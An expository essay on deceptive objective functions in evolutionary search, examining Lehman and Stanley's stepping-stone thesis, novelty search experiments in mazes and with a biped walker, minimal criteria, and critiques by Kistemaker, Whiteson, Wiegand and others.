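# Deceptive objectives, stepping stones and novelty search in open-ended discovery

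## What does it mean for a goal to mislead a search?

In computer science, a search is a procedure that looks through a large set of possible solutions for one that does a given job. It usually scores each possibility by how close it comes to a stated goal, then builds on whatever scores best. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, two computer scientists then at the University of Central Florida, began to argue in 2008 that this method breaks down when the goal is distant enough. They said that the discoveries that lead to a distant goal often look nothing like it, so anyone who measures progress by closeness to the goal will discard them. They first made the case with simulated robots in mazes. By 2015 they had extended it to science, schooling and careers, where it is much harder to test.

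A search space is the set of everything a search could produce, and each member is a candidate. An objective function scores each candidate by how close it comes to a stated goal. In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008), Lehman and Stanley used a simulated robot that had to cross a maze. Each candidate was a controller for the robot, and the objective function gave it a higher score the closer the robot was to the goal when time ran out.

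Scoring a controller by how close it gets to the goal works well in a maze without obstacles, but it misleads the search when a cul-de-sac stops just short of the goal. A controller that drives into the cul-de-sac scores highly, and small changes to it lower the score because the route that works begins by heading away from the goal. Such a controller is a local optimum, meaning that it scores higher than every controller one small change away, although a better one exists elsewhere.

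An evolutionary algorithm searches with a population of candidates, using a method borrowed from biology. It usually starts from a random population. In each round, the program makes altered copies of existing candidates by changing a small part of one or combining parts of two (variation). It scores the copies with the objective function, which researchers in this field call a fitness function (evaluation). The high scorers become the parents of the next round, and the low scorers drop out (selection). The algorithm keeps or drops a candidate based only on its present score, regardless of what its descendants might have become.

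### A trap four bits long

*iBOA* (Pelikan, Sastry and Goldberg, 2008) tests a search algorithm on the trap function, a standard problem small enough to work through by hand. A candidate is a string of four bits. The string 1111 scores 4, and any other string scores 3 minus its number of ones.

| Ones in the string | Number of such strings | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0000 | 3 |
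| 1 | 4 | 0100 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 0110 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 0111 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1111 | 4 |

Suppose a search has reached 0110, which scores 1, and can flip one bit at a time. Changing a zero to a one gives 1110 or 0111, which both score 0, while changing a one to a zero gives 0100 or 0010, which both score 2. A search that accepts only improvements must therefore change a one to a zero. Its next improvement changes the remaining one, which takes it to 0000 with a score of 3. Every neighbour of 0000 scores 2, so the search stops there, one point below the maximum. The maximum is at 1111, which differs from 0000 in every bit and whose four neighbours all score 0, the lowest score in the space.

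A search that always takes the best available flip still reaches 1111 from five of the sixteen possible starting strings: 1111 itself and the four strings with three ones. But Pelikan and his co-authors join many such blocks end to end and add up their scores. A 40-bit problem has ten blocks, one global optimum (all ones) and 1,023 other local optima. From a random start, the same search has a (5/16)¹⁰ chance of reaching the global optimum, or roughly nine in a million.

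Working with a population does not remove the difficulty. Among all sixteen strings, those with a 0 in the first position average 1.5, and those with a 1 there average 1.125. Strings that begin 00 average 2, against 1.25 for those that begin 11, and 000 still beats 111 by 2.5 to 2. Selection makes features with higher average scores more common, and here zeros average higher than ones for every feature shorter than the full block. *A Multifactorial Optimization Paradigm for Linkage Tree Genetic Algorithm* (2020) gives the general version, in which a block of k ones scores k and any other block scores k − 1 minus its number of ones. There too, ones average higher than zeros only when all k bits are considered together.

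Researchers call a search problem deceptive when following the objective function's score leads away from the goal. A stepping stone is an intermediate discovery that leads to a later one, whether or not the two resemble each other. In the trap, 0111 is a stepping stone to 1111, but a search guided by the score will usually discard 0111.

Deception comes from the combination of a scoring rule and a set of available moves, not from the goal alone. If each string is scored by its number of ones, every improving flip leads straight to 1111. If the search keeps the trap's score but can flip all four bits at once, it can get from 0000 to 1111 in a single move. Pelikan and colleagues show how much the available moves matter. Their algorithm learns from the better-scoring strings which bits belong together. It solved the four-bit traps reliably, with a number of evaluations that grew only as about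 the 1.69th power of the string's length. A simpler algorithm with the same goal and score, which kept a separate probability for each bit, failed on strings of 20 bits or more, even with extremely large populations.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, acknowledge such methods but reply that they all still depend on the score, and so remain vulnerable when it carries too little information. They leave open whether any method that relies on the score alone could cope. Their reply is fair, but there is also a question about the trap itself. It repeats one regular pattern from block to block, which a clever algorithm can learn. An artificial puzzle cannot settle whether the search spaces people care about have patterns that a program could learn in the same way.

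The 2011 chapter also loosens the definition. In David Goldberg's original 1987 sense, a problem is deceptive when combining its small building blocks does not lead to the best solution, as the averages above show for the trap. Lehman and Stanley instead call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the objective in a reasonable time. But if "deceptive" means little more than "hard to reach by following the score", then claiming that ambitious objectives are deceptive comes close to saying that hard goals are hard. Under the narrower sense, in which the score has to lead away from the goal, the claim can still be refuted.

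### From mazes to a general claim

The trap function was designed to defeat a search. Lehman and Stanley's stepping-stone thesis is that ambitious goals usually mislead a search without anyone designing them to, because the stepping stones to an ambitious discovery usually score badly on a measure of progress towards it. In the trap function, 0111 scores badly even though it differs from the goal, 1111, by only one bit. In the cases that interest Lehman and Stanley, the stepping stones score badly and don't resemble the goal either.

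In their 2008 paper, Lehman and Stanley use this idea mostly to diagnose a problem in machine learning. They point out that a simulated two-legged walker is hard to train unless the experimenter first hangs it from a string. Without the string it falls over on every attempt, so its score stays flat even when the swing of its legs improves. This failure differs from the trap because a flat score gives no direction at all, but in both cases the useful step goes unrewarded. Researchers often get round the problem with a curriculum of graded tasks, each building on the last, but Lehman and Stanley object that this takes intimate knowledge of the problem and careful oversight. Their own remedy was novelty search, which selects candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. "To achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them," they write at the end of their discussion of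 the results, likening the line to a riddle.

By 2011 Lehman and Stanley had generalized this diagnosis into the hypothesis that "most ambitious objectives do not illuminate a path to themselves". They illustrate it with human ancestry. Humans descend from flatworms but look little like them, so a breeder who tried to produce humans by picking the most human-like animal in each generation would have had no reason to keep the flatworm. They trace this mistake to a fallacy that John Stuart Mill described in the nineteenth century, the assumption that the conditions of a phenomenon must resemble it. As evidence for the hypothesis, they cite natural evolution, experiments with novelty search, and Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures with no common goal.

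A more ambitious goal can be more deceptive because the path to it is longer, and any step might fail to raise the score. For a rough calculation of our own, suppose that each step has a 90% chance of raising the score, independently of the others. The score then rises at every step with probability 0.59 on a five-step path and 0.005 on a fifty-step path. A search that accepts only improvements can't follow a path with even one dip. But there may be many paths to the same goal, and the search needs only one that rises throughout. How fast deception grows with distance therefore depends on how many alternative paths the space contains, which we can't tell from the goal alone.

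*Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman's 2015 book, extends the argument beyond the laboratory by treating every kind of achievement as a search. A painter searches the set of all possible images, most of which look like television static, and an inventor searches the set of all possible machines. The standard example is the computer. The first computers ran on vacuum tubes, devices that channel electric current through a vacuum, but the people who developed the tubes were not trying to compute anything. Someone who had set out centuries earlier to build a computer would have had no reason to begin with vacuum tubes. FoAM's reading notes on the book, also titled *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, include a more everyday example, the Chinese finger trap. The toy grips both fingers and lets go only when the wearer pushes inwards, which counts as a step backwards if progress is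 measured by how close the fingers are to freedom.

### Two strengths of the same thesis

These works conflate the weak claim that scores are poor guides to distant goals with the strong claim that people and programs best reach such goals by not pursuing them.

The trap and the maze show that a score can mislead a search, but how often this happens is an empirical question. The strong form of the claim also needs the premise that some way of searching without the goal does better. This doesn't follow from the weak form, because showing that a score misleads doesn't show what would work better.

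The book's wording varies between the two. The publisher's abstract of its opening chapter, *Questioning Objectives* (Stanley and Lehman, 2015), makes the milder claim that objectives "in many cases" hold people back from greater success. Elsewhere, in a passage that FoAM reproduces, the book says the best way to achieve greatness is "to have no objective at all". Reviewers have tended to take the stronger claim from the book. *Novelty Wins, “Straight Toward Objective” Loses!* (Hersh, 2015) summarises its lesson as that people make the best progress towards an important, difficult goal by rewarding novelty, not by heading directly for the goal.

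The strong form has a second ambiguity, which seems more serious. It could mean that giving up a goal makes a person more likely to reach that same goal, or that it makes her more likely to find something great of any kind. Evidence for one reading is not evidence for the other. Stanley and Lehman claim the first for some cases, such as mazes. But they also concede, in passages collected by FoAM, that no method can reliably reach a particular target, and that people can find greatness if they stop demanding that it take a particular form. A funder of basic research might be delighted with an unrelated breakthrough, but it would not console a patient who needs a treatment for one disease.

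Here the book cites the "no free lunch" theorem of David Wolpert and William Macready, which shows that no search algorithm is best across all possible problems. The theorem counts against any promise of a universal method, but it gives no reason to prefer novelty to objectives, since it applies equally to both.

A commenter under *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a review on the forum LessWrong, raises a more practical objection. The route-finding algorithm A* pursues a goal, and it solves mazes efficiently if it has a decent estimate of the remaining distance. It avoids the dead end because it keeps a list of the partial routes it has set aside and returns to them when its preferred route stops looking promising. So a search can keep its goal and still escape deception, at least where the program can list the next possible moves and estimate how far each would leave it from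 the goal. Nobody has such a list or estimate for an invention that does not yet exist, so the objection weakens the strong form more for mazes than for the history of technology.

### The exception for modest goals

Stanley and Lehman accept some objectives. Setting and following a goal still makes good sense if it is, in the words of a passage in FoAM, "only a stepping stone away". They make the same exception in the 2011 chapter, where they allow that one can prod a search towards a specific objective that is not too ambitious. In an interview that Farnam Street published, Stanley again accepted modest objectives and added that much of society runs on ambitious ones.

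Whether an objective is modest in this sense depends on what people have already found, and has little to do with how impressive the result is. A skyscraper was many stepping stones away for the builders of mud huts, and took centuries to reach, but it is a reasonable objective for an engineering firm that already has steel frames and lifts.

The exception is sensible, but it also lets defenders of the thesis explain away counterexamples. When someone sets a grand goal, pursues it and reaches it, a defender can always answer that it must have been closer than it looked. Testing the thesis therefore requires measuring the distance to the goal before the search begins. This is possible in a maze, because the length of the shortest route to the goal is known in advance, and Lehman and Stanley used this length as their measure of difficulty. Inventions and research programmes have no agreed measure,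 and people usually judge how far away a goal was only after somebody has reached it.

The same issue arises for AI systems that use a subquestion tree, splitting a question into smaller questions, sometimes repeatedly, and combining the answers upwards. Such a system usually has a relevance filter, a rule or judgement that keeps only the subquestions that seem to help answer the question above them. The filter rates candidates by their apparent closeness to a goal, so it acts as an objective function. If the weak form of the thesis holds for hard research questions, the filter will tend to drop the subquestions that would have led to the answer. A person who checks the tree may notice nothing wrong, because every remaining branch looks sensible. Lehman and Stanley had a similar worry about training in stages, where working out a suitable sequence of intermediate objectives for an ambitious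 objective "may be difficult or impossible to achieve a priori". Questions one step away from known answers fall under the exception, and for those a filter saves effort and loses little. A language model that judges relevance can also use more information than a distance in a maze. It can recognise that a question about vacuum tubes bears on computing, provided that somebody has already written about the connection.

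## How does novelty search work, and where has it beaten goal-directed search?

The strong form of the stepping-stone thesis holds only if some method reaches distant goals more often than a search that aims at them. Lehman and Stanley proposed novelty search as that method. It changes only the score in the usual evolutionary cycle, rating each candidate by how much its behaviour differs from behaviour the search has already produced.

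The experimenter first has to decide what counts as different behaviour, a choice called the behaviour characterisation. For the maze robot, Lehman and Stanley used the robot's position when time ran out and ignored its route. Two controllers with very different wiring therefore count as the same behaviour if they get stuck in the same corner. The number of possible controllers is effectively infinite, but the maze has a limited floor area, which is their main reason for expecting novelty search to make progress instead of wandering forever.

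### The algorithm step by step

1. The program runs the candidate, for example by letting a controller drive the robot for 400 time steps.
2. It records the candidate's behaviour, which here is the robot's end point.
3. It measures the distance from this end point to those of the current population and of the archive, a stored set of past candidates that were unusual when they first appeared.
4. It averages the k smallest distances to get the novelty score.
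5. It picks the highest scorers as parents, and their altered copies replace low scorers.
6. If a new candidate's novelty score is above a threshold, the program also adds that candidate to the archive.

The program also checks whether each candidate happens to have reached the goal, because the novelty score gives no signal to stop.

Lehman and Stanley call the quantity in step 4 sparseness, since it is high where few earlier candidates have ended up:

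ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the candidate's behaviour, μ₁ is its nearest neighbour, μ₂ the next nearest, and so on. The experimenter chooses k and the distance measure. Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011) write the sum this way in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*. Lehman and Stanley start it at zero instead, which is equivalent if the zeroth neighbour is the candidate itself.

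Suppose that k is 2, the archive holds the end points (0,0), (1,0) and (5,5), and the goal is at (0,2). To keep the sums short, leave out the rest of the population. Two new candidates arrive:

| End point | Distance to the goal | Two smallest distances to the archive | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1.41 | 1 and 1.41 | 1.21 |
| (4,0) | 4.47 | 3 and 4 | 3.5 |

An objective function would score (1,1) higher than (4,0). Novelty search selects (4,0), although that point is more than three times as far from the goal, because the search has already visited the area around (1,1).

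Suppose (4,0) now joins the archive. A later candidate at (4,1) would have scored 3.64 before this but now scores only 2.08, so the search gains much less by returning to that area. A candidate exactly on the goal would score 2.12, which is less than (4,0) scored and slightly more than (4,1) scores now. The goal gets no special credit, and the search reaches it by using up the other places that would have counted as new. The score contains no information about where the goal is, although one could still call it an objective because the program maximises it.

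In the 2008 experiments, k was 15 and the population was 250. The archive threshold fell by 5% if 2,500 evaluations passed without an addition and rose by 20% if more than four candidates got in during that time. Every candidate also had a 0.1% chance of entering regardless of its score. The archive is meant to stop the population from drifting back to places it has already left, but it may not need to keep entries for long. In a later test, Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, kept only the 250 most recent entries, and novelty search still solved their harder maze in all 40 runs.

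### Two mazes

The robot had six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that indicated the direction of the goal. A neural network turned these readings into steering and forward motion. Lehman and Stanley evolved the networks with NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), an algorithm that starts with small networks and gradually adds nodes and connections.

They compared three versions of NEAT with identical settings. One selected for novelty, one selected for ending close to the goal, and one handed out scores at random. The robot could sense the direction of the goal in all three, so "ignoring the objective" describes how the program chose parents and not what the robot could perceive. Each version had 40 runs per maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations in a run, and a robot solved the maze by finishing within five units of the goal. Lehman and Stanley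 reported these results:

| Maze | Selection by | Runs solved | Mean evaluations to a solution | Mean connections in the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 24.6 |
| Medium | Closeness to goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 66.7 |
| Medium | Random scores | 21 of 40 | – | – |
| Hard | Novelty | 39 of 40 | 35,109 | 33.5 |
| Hard | Closeness to goal | 3 of 40 | – | – |
| Hard | Random scores | 4 of 40 | – | – |

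In the medium maze the objective function only slows the search down. In the hard maze it does no better than random scores.

Both mazes have cul-de-sacs near the goal. In the medium maze, a robot that gets partway along the true route already scores higher than one in the dead end, so selection starts to favour the true route before any robot has finished it. In the hard maze, the true route first leads through areas with much lower scores, so selection discards the controllers that set off along it. When Lehman and Stanley plotted the end points from typical runs, those from goal-directed search were clustered around the dead ends, while those from novelty search were spread fairly evenly over the whole floor.

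The goal-directed version got stuck even though it was more sophisticated than simple hill-climbing. It used NEAT, which protects diversity by making similar networks compete mainly with each other.

A second problem with the distance score is that it discards most of the information about position. All points on a circle around the goal get the same score, even if one is in a dead end and another is halfway along the true route. Lehman and Stanley tested how much this matters by running novelty search with the distance score as the behaviour characterisation, so that the program rewarded unusual distances from the goal instead of short ones. It solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs.

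I think that result is the most informative one in the article. Rewarding unusual values of the same single number, instead of good ones, raised the count of successful runs from 3 to 11. Recording the robot's actual position raised it to 39. So most of the improvement appeared only once the program had a better description of what the robot did, and giving up the goal accounts for the smaller part.

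Novelty search can use a crude description of behavior, as long as the description groups nearby places together. Lehman and Stanley laid grids over the hard maze and treated all end points in the same square as identical. Performance hardly changed until the grid was reduced to four squares by four. Even then, novelty search needed an average of 117,107 evaluations, about three times the usual number, to solve a maze that goal-directed search usually failed to solve.

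*Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) gives a further reason why the method might work, which is that novelty scoring favours candidates whose offspring land far away in behaviour space. If so, the population should become better at producing new behaviour as the search goes on, in addition to keeping a record of where it has been.

### A robot that has to walk

Novelty is easy to describe in a maze, because position is nearly all that matters. For a harder test, Lehman and Stanley simulated a two-legged robot in three dimensions and gave it 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Its network had only two inputs, which signalled whether each foot was touching the ground, and no information about tilt or joint angles. They also left out the help that researchers usually build in, such as forcing the two legs to move symmetrically.

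The objective function was the robot's squared distance from the start. Novelty search characterised a robot's behaviour by the position of its centre of mass at the end of each second, repeating the last position if the robot fell.

In 50 runs of each method, the best walkers from novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for goal-directed search. The farthest any robot walked was 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with goal-directed search. Only three of the 50 goal-directed runs produced a robot that travelled more than four metres.

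No string holds the robot up, so most early controllers fall over, and the objective function rewards whichever falls farthest. Over 40% of the goal-directed runs ended with gaits of fewer than four steps, while 80% of the novelty runs found a repeating stride. Novelty search also rewards new ways of falling, but these run out, and after that a robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything different.

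The comparison is harder to interpret than the one in the mazes. Novelty search received a position for every second of the walk, while the objective function used only the final distance. Lehman and Stanley reply that an objective function could not use the extra positions without favouring a particular style of walking. This is probably true, but part of the advantage may again come from a richer description of behaviour. The standard deviation for novelty search was also 2.57 metres, more than twice that for objective-based search, so a few very good walkers raised its average.

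In both domains, novelty search found smaller networks. Its best walkers averaged 88 connections, compared with 273 for goal-directed search. In their first paper, Lehman and Stanley suggested that searching with an objective function often misses compact solutions because they lie behind deceptive regions. The medium maze result may have a simpler explanation, since NEAT adds structure as it runs and the goal-directed runs there took three times as long to finish.

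Other experiments suggest that the effect doesn't depend on NEAT. Lehman and Stanley report that Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment in 2009 with a different evolutionary algorithm that started from random networks and didn't protect genetic diversity. Selecting for novelty alone again found solutions fastest, although adding the objective function produced more exact ones. Lehman and Stanley also evolved small programs instead of neural networks, and novelty search beat goal-directed search on a version of the maze and on a standard benchmark in which an artificial ant has to find food.

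### What the outer walls were doing

Both mazes were enclosed by walls. Lehman and Stanley then removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that a robot could drive away into empty space, and ran each method 100 times. Novelty search solved the open maze in 5 runs and goal-directed search solved it in 2, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

Novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs in the closed maze, but in only 5 of 100 in the open one. In a closed maze, a robot rewarded for ending up somewhere new soon runs out of easy places to reach and must learn to get round walls, which steers the search towards the goal. In the open maze, it can earn a high score each time by going a little farther out, or off at a slightly different angle, without learning anything about the maze.

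Lehman and Stanley point out that the objective function did no better here, and that novelty search's failure is no reason to expect a goal-directed search to succeed. That's fair, but it doesn't support the strong form of the thesis. They also expect novelty search to have trouble in pattern classification, where nothing like walls or gravity limits what a candidate can do. Novelty search also doesn't tend to refine a solution once it has found one.

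Giuseppe Cuccu and Faustino Gomez reached a similar result in 2011 on a task with a much larger space of possible solutions, where selecting for novelty alone gave no advantage over selecting for fitness. They had more success using novelty to keep a goal-directed search diverse. According to *NOVELEAT*, a student paper that describes their method, they combined the novelty and fitness scores into one.

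### Choosing what counts as new

A large behaviour space does not always hurt novelty search. Lehman and Stanley described each behaviour in the closed hard maze with 400 numbers by recording the robot's position 200 times per run, and novelty search did about as well as before. They credited NEAT, which starts with small networks, so simple behaviours appear before chaotic ones.

Kistemaker and Whiteson found another explanation by building a task where they could control every feature. Each candidate was four points on a 100-by-100 grid, and the task was to move the first point from one corner to the opposite one. The other three points had no effect. When the behaviour characterisation contained only the first point, novelty search needed 63,440 evaluations on average. When it also contained two of the irrelevant points, 21 of 70 runs failed to find the solution within two million evaluations,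 and with all three, 29 failed.

This is unsurprising, because going from one point to four raises the number of possible arrangements from 10,000 to 10¹⁶, nearly all of them useless. The 400 numbers in the hard maze were different because a robot's position at one moment largely determines its position at the next. Kistemaker and Whiteson measured a high correlation between positions in that maze, so the extra numbers added little new information.

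They also showed that a smaller behaviour space can be worse. Their grid is symmetrical about the diagonal that joins the start to the goal. When they treated mirror-image cells as the same behaviour, the average number of evaluations fell from 63,440 to 27,427. Folding the grid along the other diagonal produced exactly as many behaviours, but it made the goal count as the same place as the start, and only 6 of 70 runs succeeded.

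They argue that a characterisation should merge two candidates only if their descendants have similar prospects. They define a candidate's descendant fitness probability as the chance that its descendants will have a given fitness after a given number of generations. Merging candidates with the same probabilities saves the search from exploring the same possibilities twice, but if the probabilities are very different, merging can make a stepping stone indistinguishable from a dead end, as the distance score did in the hard maze.

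The grid experiment shows how much novelty search depends on a choice the experimenter makes before the search starts. I would not read the results as goal-directed search beating novelty search, because Kistemaker and Whiteson did not run a goal-directed search on the grid. The open grid also isn't deceptive, because every move of the first point towards the far corner raises the score, so an ordinary objective function should handle it easily.

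Choosing what to record about a robot's behavior is hard to get right even for a simple maze. Kistemaker and Whiteson compared recording only the robot's end point with recording eight positions along the way. The end point alone did better in the medium maze, made no difference in the hard maze, and did much worse in a new star-shaped maze, contrary to what they had predicted. They suspect that many robots got stuck in the star-shaped maze's narrow corridors and so looked alike at the end despite having taken different routes.

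To design a behaviour characterisation, a person needs to know which features of behaviour matter, but not in which direction they should change. Writing a good objective function requires knowing both, so novelty search has a real advantage in problems where the direction is misleading. But nobody can calculate descendant fitness probability for a realistic problem without more or less solving it first. Kistemaker and Whiteson conclude that finding a good characterisation may be as difficult as the original problem.

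### Minimal criteria

Lehman and Stanley introduced minimal criteria novelty search in *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (2010) to deal with oversized behaviour spaces. The idea came from biology, where organisms live in vastly different ways but every lineage that continues has to survive and reproduce. Beyond that, evolution does not require progress toward any goal.

The algorithm adds one test to novelty search. A candidate that does not meet a stated minimum gets a novelty score of zero, however unusual it is, and the rest compete on novelty as before. In the maze without outer walls, for example, the minimum could be to finish inside the maze. Driving off into empty space would then score zero, so the rule would replace the missing walls. Kistemaker and Whiteson describe the method as a way to speed up novelty search by using knowledge of the problem to shrink the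 behaviour space, and say that Lehman and Stanley demonstrated this speed-up.

The minimum is hard to set. If no candidate in the first population meets it, they all score zero and selection is random. If the minimum is defined in terms of the goal, it can bring the deception back. Suppose that, in the earlier example, every candidate had to finish within four units of the goal. The candidate at (4,0) is 4.47 units away, so its score would drop from 3.5 to zero, and the program would select (1,1), as it would under the objective function. A minimum is safe only if the stepping stones also meet it, and the experimenter usually doesn't know what they are.

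Later work moved the idea away from reaching a particular goal. Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, describe a simulated world called Chromaria, where a creature reproduces if it plants itself somewhere with colours similar to its own. Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, evolved mazes alongside the agents that had to solve them. A single run produced a wide range of mazes, none specified in advance, and agents that could solve them. This is evidence that a search without a goal can find many things that work, but it doesn't show that the search will reach a chosen one.

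## Is novelty itself an objective?

Lehman and Stanley argue in their 2011 chapter that novelty is not an objective in the usual sense, even though novelty search, like a goal-directed search, scores every candidate and breeds from the highest scorers. They say that an objective in evolutionary computation has always described an area of the search space where the experimenter wants the search to go. Novelty favours no area, because a candidate's score depends on what the search has already produced. The score therefore keeps changing, and it has little to do with the problem the experimenter hopes to solve. Lehman and Stanley expect people to go on arguing about the word, but they think a technical vocabulary should distinguish the two incentives.

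Their reply deals with only one meaning of "objective". The word can mean a quantity the program maximises at each step, a fixed target state the search should reach, or somebody's purpose in running the search. In a goal-directed maze search, these match so closely that nobody needs to separate them, but in novelty search they differ.

### Quantity, target and purpose

Novelty search maximises a quantity, but that quantity changes during the run. In the earlier example, a robot that stopped at (4,1) scored much lower once its neighbour entered the archive, although its behaviour was the same. Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) point out in *Novelty search* that the usual landscape of peaks and valleys holds within one generation but not over a whole run. A population that settles on a peak lowers the novelty scores there by crowding it, so novelty search cannot stay stuck in a dead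 end for long.

This protection depends on keeping a record of past behaviours. In *BR-NS*, Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2021) study how a novelty-based search can return to behaviours it has already left. They note that earlier searches that measured novelty only against the current population seem to have explored less reliably than searches with an archive.

Whether novelty search has a target is harder to settle. As Lehman and Stanley say, no single end point in the maze is the target. But Wiegand (2021) argues in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge* that they should look at the archive instead, because that is what the algorithm improves. A good archive leaves no large gaps and does not crowd its members together. A set that meets both conditions is called an ε-net, meaning that every point in the space lies within a distance ε of some member and no two members lie within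 ε of each other. If Wiegand is right, there is a definite state in which the search is complete.

Wiegand tested this on a simplified version in which each candidate was a list of five numbers and novelty was the distance between lists. By his measure, the search converged within 500 generations with all seven population settings he tried, even though the numbers were unbounded. The measure is questionable, however, because how well a set is packed depends on its closest pair, and Wiegand estimates packing from the most distant pair. The distance between that pair can only rise as the archive grows. He dates convergence to the generation in which this distance overtakes the size of the largest gap, which would tend to happen in any archive that keeps spreading.

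Whatever the experiment shows, an evenly covered maze floor is a goal for the archive, though not for any single robot. The novelty score can mislead a search even about this goal. If a controller needs three changes to its network before it can turn a corner, and the first two don't change where it ends up, the novelty score doesn't favor keeping either. Lehman and Stanley concede something close to this when they write that nobody knows in advance how to enter the sparse regions, just as nobody knows how to construct a solution near the goal.

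Lehman and Stanley ran their maze experiments to get robots across mazes, and they counted the successes. Bowman and Grindrod (2022), in *Desperately Searching for Something*, say that novelty search has conflicting "meta-objectives", which are to reach far across the space and to leave no large gaps in it. They also credit Wiegand with the more awkward question of how anyone decided which space to search. Lehman and Stanley's riddle about abandoning one's highest goals is much less mysterious if the goal is still the experimenter's reason for running the program, even though the program no longer tries to maximise it.

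### Covering the space evenly

Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx claim that novelty search, in the long run, behaves like uniform random search in the behaviour space. Selection keeps moving the population towards less explored regions until every region has received about the same share of candidates.

One of the strongest points in favor of novelty search is that it approximates random sampling of end points, which nobody can do directly. A program can easily draw controllers at random, but nobody knows which controller ends up where, and thousands of random controllers may all stop in the same few places. Bowman and Grindrod report the claim as if it concerned sampling the parameter space, which for the robot would be the space of controllers. That would make the algorithm nearly worthless, since random parameters are easy to generate.

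The claim is a model that its three authors checked against one classical experiment. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024), a theoretical paper on a related family of algorithms, calls it a hypothesis. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, by the same three researchers and Giuseppe Paolo, argues that uniform coverage is useful because, when nobody knows where the useful behaviours lie, uniform sampling gives the shortest average wait for one of them. By the same reasoning, uniform sampling wastes effort once someone has an idea where to look.

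In a large space, random sampling can take hopelessly long to find a success. Suppose that a behaviour succeeds only if each of the numbers describing it falls within one particular tenth of its range. With two numbers, one uniform draw in a hundred succeeds. With six, one in a million does, and with twenty, one in 10²⁰. Extra samples also fill the space slowly. When Bowman and Grindrod spread 4,096 points through a six-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a typical location was 0.189 from the nearest point. With 117,649 points, nearly 29 times as many, the distance was still 0.104.

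Uniform coverage is also a limit that a real search may never approach. On Kistemaker and Whiteson's grid, only the first point had to reach its corner, so one arrangement in 10,000 solved the task no matter how many irrelevant points the characterisation included. Uniform sampling would therefore have needed 10,000 attempts on average in every version. Novelty search needed more than six times as many even when it recorded the first point alone, and when it recorded all four, it often used up two million evaluations without success. With four points, the search could keep finding novel arrangements by moving the three irrelevant ones, long before it had to move the first into the far corner.

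Lehman and Stanley respond to concerns about the size of the behaviour space by arguing that novelty search will spread loosely across even a vast one and find representative behaviours, some of which may be solutions. Meyerson and Miikkulainen (2017) are less hopeful, warning in *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination* that in a large space the search can use most of its resources on regions that will never lead anywhere promising. Lehman and Stanley's own data partly support both views. They generated 360 random mazes with shortest routes between 10 and 100 steps long, and novelty search solved significantly more of them than goal-directed search did. But no method reliably solved more than a few of the mazes with routes longer than 80 steps, and they accept that novelty search is not guaranteed to find a specific objective as problems get harder.

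### What the end position gives away

The experimenter's purpose gets back into novelty search through the behaviour characterisation. In the maze, novelty search and objective-based search both score the robot by its end position, but novelty search doesn't use the goal's location. The experimenter chose end position knowing that solving a maze means reaching a particular place. That choice ensures that a search covering all reachable behaviours will eventually cover the goal.

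*Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* offers a useful contrast. If the experimenter recorded the direction the robot faced at the end instead of its position, a robot could produce every possible behaviour by turning on the spot, without exploring the maze. The algorithm would be useless, even though it would be unchanged and still have no stated goal.

Researchers who use the method are fairly open about this. Meyerson and Miikkulainen say that designers usually choose a characterisation to align with a fitness measure or with some notion of what is interesting. *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) states that the experimenter must tailor a hand-designed space using prior knowledge of the system and the task. *Agent Spaces* (2021) goes further, concluding that exploration, diversity and the eventual reward all depend on the practitioner's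 beliefs. Some programs now construct the behaviour space automatically, but *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* states that the space must still make sense for the task.

The characterisation still doesn't rank one position above another, so it isn't an objective function. But these points do limit what the maze results can show about distant goals. Someone in 1750 who wanted a computing machine, and decided to collect devices that differed from one another, would still have had to choose which differences to record. They probably wouldn't have thought to record how a device carries current through a vacuum.

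### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems of Wolpert and Macready are relevant here, but less than people sometimes suppose. They concern searches through a finite set of candidates. If every possible assignment of scores to candidates is equally likely, all algorithms that never test the same candidate twice do equally well on average.

Suppose three candidates, A, B and C, each score either 0 or 1, which gives eight possible assignments of scores. If a search tests A and finds that it scores 1, four assignments remain. B and C each score 1 in two of them, so the result for A gives no reason to try one before the other. Averaged over those four assignments, no rule for choosing between B and C does better than another.

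Lehman and Stanley correctly cite the result to show that no method can be immune to deception on every problem. They then write that anyone who accepts this should consider searches with no fixed objective, but the theorems cover those searches too. The theorems also don't imply that novelty search and goal-directed search are equally good in practice, because real problems are not arbitrary assignments of scores. For example, similar controllers often behave similarly, and the walls of a maze are fixed.

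Novelty search has one modest advantage wherever the goal lies. If success depends only on the recorded behaviour, testing a second controller that stops in the same corner as the first is a waste, and selecting for novelty avoids many of these repeats. But the assumption that success depends only on the recorded behaviour is itself knowledge about the problem, supplied by the person who chose the characterisation.

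### Asking a model what is interesting

A distance measure of novelty rewards every recorded difference, including differences that nobody cares about. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) reports that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains, and proposes letting a person help steer it. People are slow, however, and more recent systems use a language model instead.

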